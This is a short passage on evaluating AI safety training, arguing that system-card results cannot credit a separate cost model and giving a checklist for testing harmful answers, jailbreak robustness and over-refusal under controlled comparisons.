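System cards report results for whole systems. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with separate classifiers and later checks for misuse, and Anthropic found that the system prompt on claude.ai made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better. New versions also differ in pretraining, size and data. None of these results can show that a separate cost model improved the balance. Showing that requires comparing two versions of the same model, trained on the same data with and without the cost model, and tested with the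 same system prompt and classifiers.

### Acceptance checklist

Before accepting that a method has improved the balance, check that:

- The results list harmful answers separately for plain requests and jailbreaks.
- The same policy, with the same settings, took an over-refusal test that is hard enough for current models.
- Ordinary abilities have not fallen, and someone has read a sample of the answers.
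- The main judge did not train the policy or choose its data, and people have checked the judge on answers from both the old and new policies.
- Each method has results for several settings, with equal effort spent on tuning, and the new curve beats mixtures of the old policies.
- The difference is larger than chance would explain, and win rates include the number of ties.
- A controlled comparison changes only the part that gets the credit.
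- For a deployed product, the tests cover the whole service, including its system prompt, classifiers and any switch to another model.
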